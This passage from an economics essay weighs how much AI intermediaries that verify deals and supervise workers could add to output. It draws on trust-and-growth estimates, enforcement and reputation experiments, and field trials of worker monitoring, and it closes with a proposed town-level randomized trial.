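Generalized trust is a diffuse and partly inherited belief, and it could affect the economy in ways that have little to do with any particular deal. People who trust strangers may vote for different policies, share ideas more freely or leave more decisions to their staff. An AI intermediary changes only the deals that pass through it. Someone who safely buys a phone through an AI system may be no more willing to share an idea with a stranger. If much of the benefit of trust comes from dealings that no AI oversees, the estimated effect of trust on growth will overstate the effect an AI intermediary can have.

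The growth figure may also partly reflect honest conduct and the rule of law, as the lost-wallet data and some of Bjørnskov's results suggest. If those, rather than trust itself, make countries richer, an AI system that only made people more trusting would bring little benefit, while one that prevented cheating might bring a lot. We can't use the growth figure to estimate how much, because nobody knows how many points of survey trust a reliable AI intermediary is equivalent to.

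Deloitte's figure also describes faster growth year after year, whereas cheaper deals more plausibly raise the level of output once. A rough formula for that gain is

share of output affected × trust cost × share of the cost removed,

where the trust cost is what people spend on checking, contracts and losses from fraud, as a share of the value of the affected output. If AI intermediaries affect 10 percent of output, the trust cost is 3 percent and they remove half of it, output rises by 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percent. These inputs are assumptions, not measurements, so the table shows what happens when they change.

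| Output affected | Trust cost | Share removed | One-time gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | half | 0.15% |
| 30% | 5% | half | 0.75% |
| 50% | 10% | half | 2.5% |
| 100% | 20% | half | 10% |

If the 0.15 percent gain arrived over five years, annual growth would be 0.03 percentage points higher for those years and then return to its old rate. At Deloitte's half a point a year, an economy would gain as much in under four months. Trust costs would have to equal a fifth of the economy's output for a single gain, as in the last row of the table, to match twenty years of growth at Deloitte's rate (about 10 percent).

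The cost of the AI also reduces the gain. If running it cost 1 percent of the value of the affected output, the gain would fall from 0.15 percent to 0.05 percent. But a more productive economy attracts investment, which eventually raises the gain by about half in a standard growth model where capital earns a third of all income.

A lasting rise in the growth rate would need a continuing source of new gains, and research is the obvious candidate. Evans and colleagues point out that scientists and engineers constantly build on what others tell them, so AI systems whose statements people could rely on might contribute more to science and technology. That contribution could matter more than any saving on contracts, but cross-country data on trust between people can't show how large it would be.

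### Does verification replace trust or build it?

The effect of an AI intermediary also depends on how its users behave when they deal with people without it. Verified deals could make people more suspicious elsewhere, which would offset some of the gain, or more trusting, which would add to it. Researchers disagree about which to expect. Robbins (2016) describes a body of work in which constraints such as contracts raise trust in the short run but undermine it in the long run, because people credit the constraint for each other's good behavior.

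Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, offer a model in which the effect depends on how well enforcement works. One person decides whether to enter a contract, and the other decides whether to honor it. If both do, each earns 1. If the second person cheats, a court catches the cheat with probability *p*. The victim then still receives 1, and the cheat gets 1 − *c*, where *c* is the legal cost. If the court fails, the victim loses *a* and the cheat earns 1 + *b*. A selfish person cheats if

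*p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*),

and entering the contract pays, even with a known cheat, if

*p* > *a*/(1 + *a*).

With *a* = 1, *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.5, cheating earns less than behaving well when the probability is above 0.75, so even dishonest people behave well. Below 0.5, people enter contracts only with partners who seem honest, so honest people get more contracts and honesty spreads. Between those values, people will deal with anyone, because the court usually compensates them if they are cheated. At 0.6, a contract with a known cheat is still worth 0.2 on average. The cheat earns 1.3 and an honest partner only 1, so honesty gradually dies out.

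Bohnet and colleagues' laboratory experiment supported this prediction. The benefit of weak enforcement depends on people being able to recognize honest partners, which may be hard online. But moderate enforcement is a concern for AI intermediaries. A system that caught 60 percent of cheats could reduce honesty more than one that caught 30 percent, because users would stop being careful before cheats had a reason to stop.

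The type of protection seems to matter as well as its strength. For *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (2015), Kuwabara had 101 students play clients in an online market. In each round a student had 10 points and could hire an agent for up to ten hours at one point an hour. Each hour returned 3 points if the service was good and half a point if it was bad. Unknown to the students, a computer played the agents and always gave good service.

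Some students had no protection. Others had a contract that would very probably fine a bad agent, could see agents' ratings, or dealt with the same agent throughout. After eight rounds, Kuwabara moved everyone to a market with new agents and no protection. Students who had used contracts had been hiring agents for nearly all ten hours, but in the new market they hired them for fewer hours than students who had never had protection. Students who had used ratings hired agents for about 1.6 hours more than the never-protected group, and those who had kept one agent did not differ from that group.

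In a second experiment, Kuwabara weakened the contracts until they produced about as much trust as the ratings did. Students who had used ratings still trusted more once the protection was gone. They also agreed more with statements such as "most people are basically honest", averaging 5.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 after contracts. Kuwabara argues that a contract removes so much risk that clients learn nothing about the agents, while ratings leave enough risk for people to see themselves and others as trustworthy.

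These were small groups of students, with only 23 to 30 in each version of the first market, and their agents never cheated. Users of a real reputation system that exposed cheats every week might instead learn to distrust strangers. Strahringer and Corten, in *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange?*, raise the separate concern that such systems may weaken lasting relationships, because people commit to a partner partly to avoid uncertainty. Still, the results suggest that an AI intermediary that reports on partners' past conduct would damage trust in strangers less than one that makes cheating impossible.

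Workers may also resent being watched and put in less effort. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated a well-known experiment on this four times, with 476 people. It confirmed the effect, but the harm usually wasn't large enough to cancel the benefits of control. Among another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose, the harm outweighed the benefits. Surveys that ask workers how they would react to an AI supervisor may therefore exaggerate the harm.

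Evidence from workplaces is mixed. De Rochambeau found in *Essays on Development Economics* that trucking managers in Liberia put tracking devices only on the drivers they trusted least. The devices helped overall but had a negative effect on borderline drivers, perhaps because some of them had been working hard without supervision. Cai, Luo and Wang (2025) report in *Money or Monitoring* that closer monitoring of workers in China improved the quality of their work but also made more of them quit. Both findings count against giving every worker an AI supervisor rather than letting managers decide where one is needed.

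### Firms that can finally delegate

The growth figure could also be too low for AI intermediaries, although most of the reasons given so far for doubting it suggest that it is too high. The 0.15 percent calculation counts only savings on deals that people already make. An owner who never opens a second plant for fear of dishonest managers spends nothing on checking them, so the trust cost doesn't include the lost plant. Shahidi and colleagues expect the more important effect of AI agents to be "undertakings that would not have been attempted at all".

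In the earlier example of a trusting firm and a distrustful one, total output rose by nearly 2 percent when a tenth of all workers moved to the firm that delegated more. If AI supervisors had that effect across a country, the gain would be more than ten times the 0.15 percent. It would still be a one-time gain, but it might look like faster growth for decades while firms expanded.

The best evidence that monitoring can release firms in this way comes from a trial of simple trackers, rather than AI, in Kenyan minibuses. Owners there usually hire a driver by the day and set a revenue target. The driver keeps any fares above the target and the owner pays for repairs, so drivers have a reason to take rough shortcuts that damage the vehicle. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, put trackers in minibuses and randomly chose which owners could see the data.

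The trial covered 255 vehicles for six months, and drivers in both groups knew about the trackers. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024), owners with the tracking data lowered their targets by about 5 percent. Repair costs fell by roughly 45 percent, and profits had risen by almost 14 percent by the fourth month. These owners were about 13 percentage points more likely to add a vehicle, although Kelley and colleagues call this evidence only "suggestive".

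Verification seems to have built trust here. Owners said they trusted their drivers more, and 98 percent of the drivers preferred working with the device, mainly because it improved their relationship with the owner. Honest drivers previously had no way to prove their honesty to skeptical owners. This was trust in a particular driver, however, and the trial did not show that owners came to think better of strangers.

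Some of the owners' gains were also losses to the drivers. The drivers took in about as much money as before but worked about 10 percent longer, in a job where 14-hour days were already common. In an earlier version of the study, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), Kelley and colleagues used a model to value both sides' positions. The owner gained about $41 and the driver lost about $31, so together they gained only about $10. Counting only the owner's gain would overstate the combined benefit by a factor of about four.

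The model may understate the benefits to both drivers and owners. It counts the driver's effort and risk but not the relief of working for an owner who believes what the driver says, which drivers said they valued. The owner's $41 also looks small beside the measured rise in profits. Kelley's *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth* puts that rise at about $600 over six months, for a device that cost $125. Passengers gained little, since speeding and sharp braking did not become less common. Speeding alerts fell by a third only when the researchers paid drivers $6 a day to drive safely. Owners had used the data to protect their vehicles, and an AI supervisor that answers to an owner may likewise do little for anyone else.

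Some of the largest gains from AI intermediaries might have nothing to do with trust. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two sides of a market, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. The method requires everyone to rank a long list of options, which few people have the patience for. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI agents could work out these rankings for their users. If so, more people might end up in jobs that suit them without any increase in trust. The growth figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what AI intermediaries could achieve.

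### A trial that would settle more

Giving AI intermediaries to randomly chosen places and measuring the outcomes would produce a better estimate. Kelley warns that the Kenyan results might change if every minibus in Nairobi had a tracker, so a trial should randomize whole towns and vary the share of firms with access in each.

To see why both are needed, suppose half the firms in some towns get the AI. Those firms each gain 10, partly by taking customers from the other half, which each lose 4. Comparing the two halves would suggest the AI is worth 14 per firm. Comparing all firms in these towns with firms in towns without the AI would show the true average gain of 3.

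Total output would be a poor outcome to measure. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs roughly

16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

towns in each group, where *δ* is the effect and *σ* is the usual spread (standard deviation) between similar towns. If output varies by 10 percent between towns, detecting a gain of 0.15 percent would take about 140,000 towns in total. Detecting a gain of 2 percent would take about 800, so a trial of realistic size could test the hopeful case about firms that expand but would miss a small saving on contracts.

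Researchers should instead measure the surplus from each deal, which is the most the buyer would have paid minus the least the seller would have accepted. They could ask each side for its amount privately before bargaining starts. The welfare gain from trade would be the total surplus for everyone in town with access to the AI, minus the total without access, minus the cost of the AI. Workers' hours and stress would have to be measured separately.

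Detecting fraud requires independent inspectors, because victims often don't complain and an AI system can't report the cheating it misses. The inspectors should also check things the AI doesn't monitor. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, explain how cheating can shift to unmonitored behavior. They studied whether American truck drivers broke other safety rules more often once electronic devices recorded their working hours. Similarly, a supplier might start to skimp on materials once an AI verifies its delivery dates.

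One group of towns should get an AI assistant that keeps records and drafts contracts but doesn't verify anything or report to the other side. Any extra benefit in the towns with the full system would then come from verification.

To measure trust outside the system, researchers could borrow Kuwabara's design and have users play a trust game with strangers without any AI. They could also withdraw the AI from some towns after a year and compare them with towns that never had it. If people in the withdrawal towns then dealt with strangers less, the AI would have replaced trust. If they dealt with strangers more, it would have helped to build trust.

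The trial would have to run for several years in the remaining towns to distinguish a one-time gain from lasting growth. If towns with the AI were 2 percent richer after three years and still 2 percent richer after eight, the AI would have raised the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Researchers could justify using a growth rate such as Deloitte's only if the gap kept widening, and they would still have to rule out that firms were slowly expanding toward a new level.
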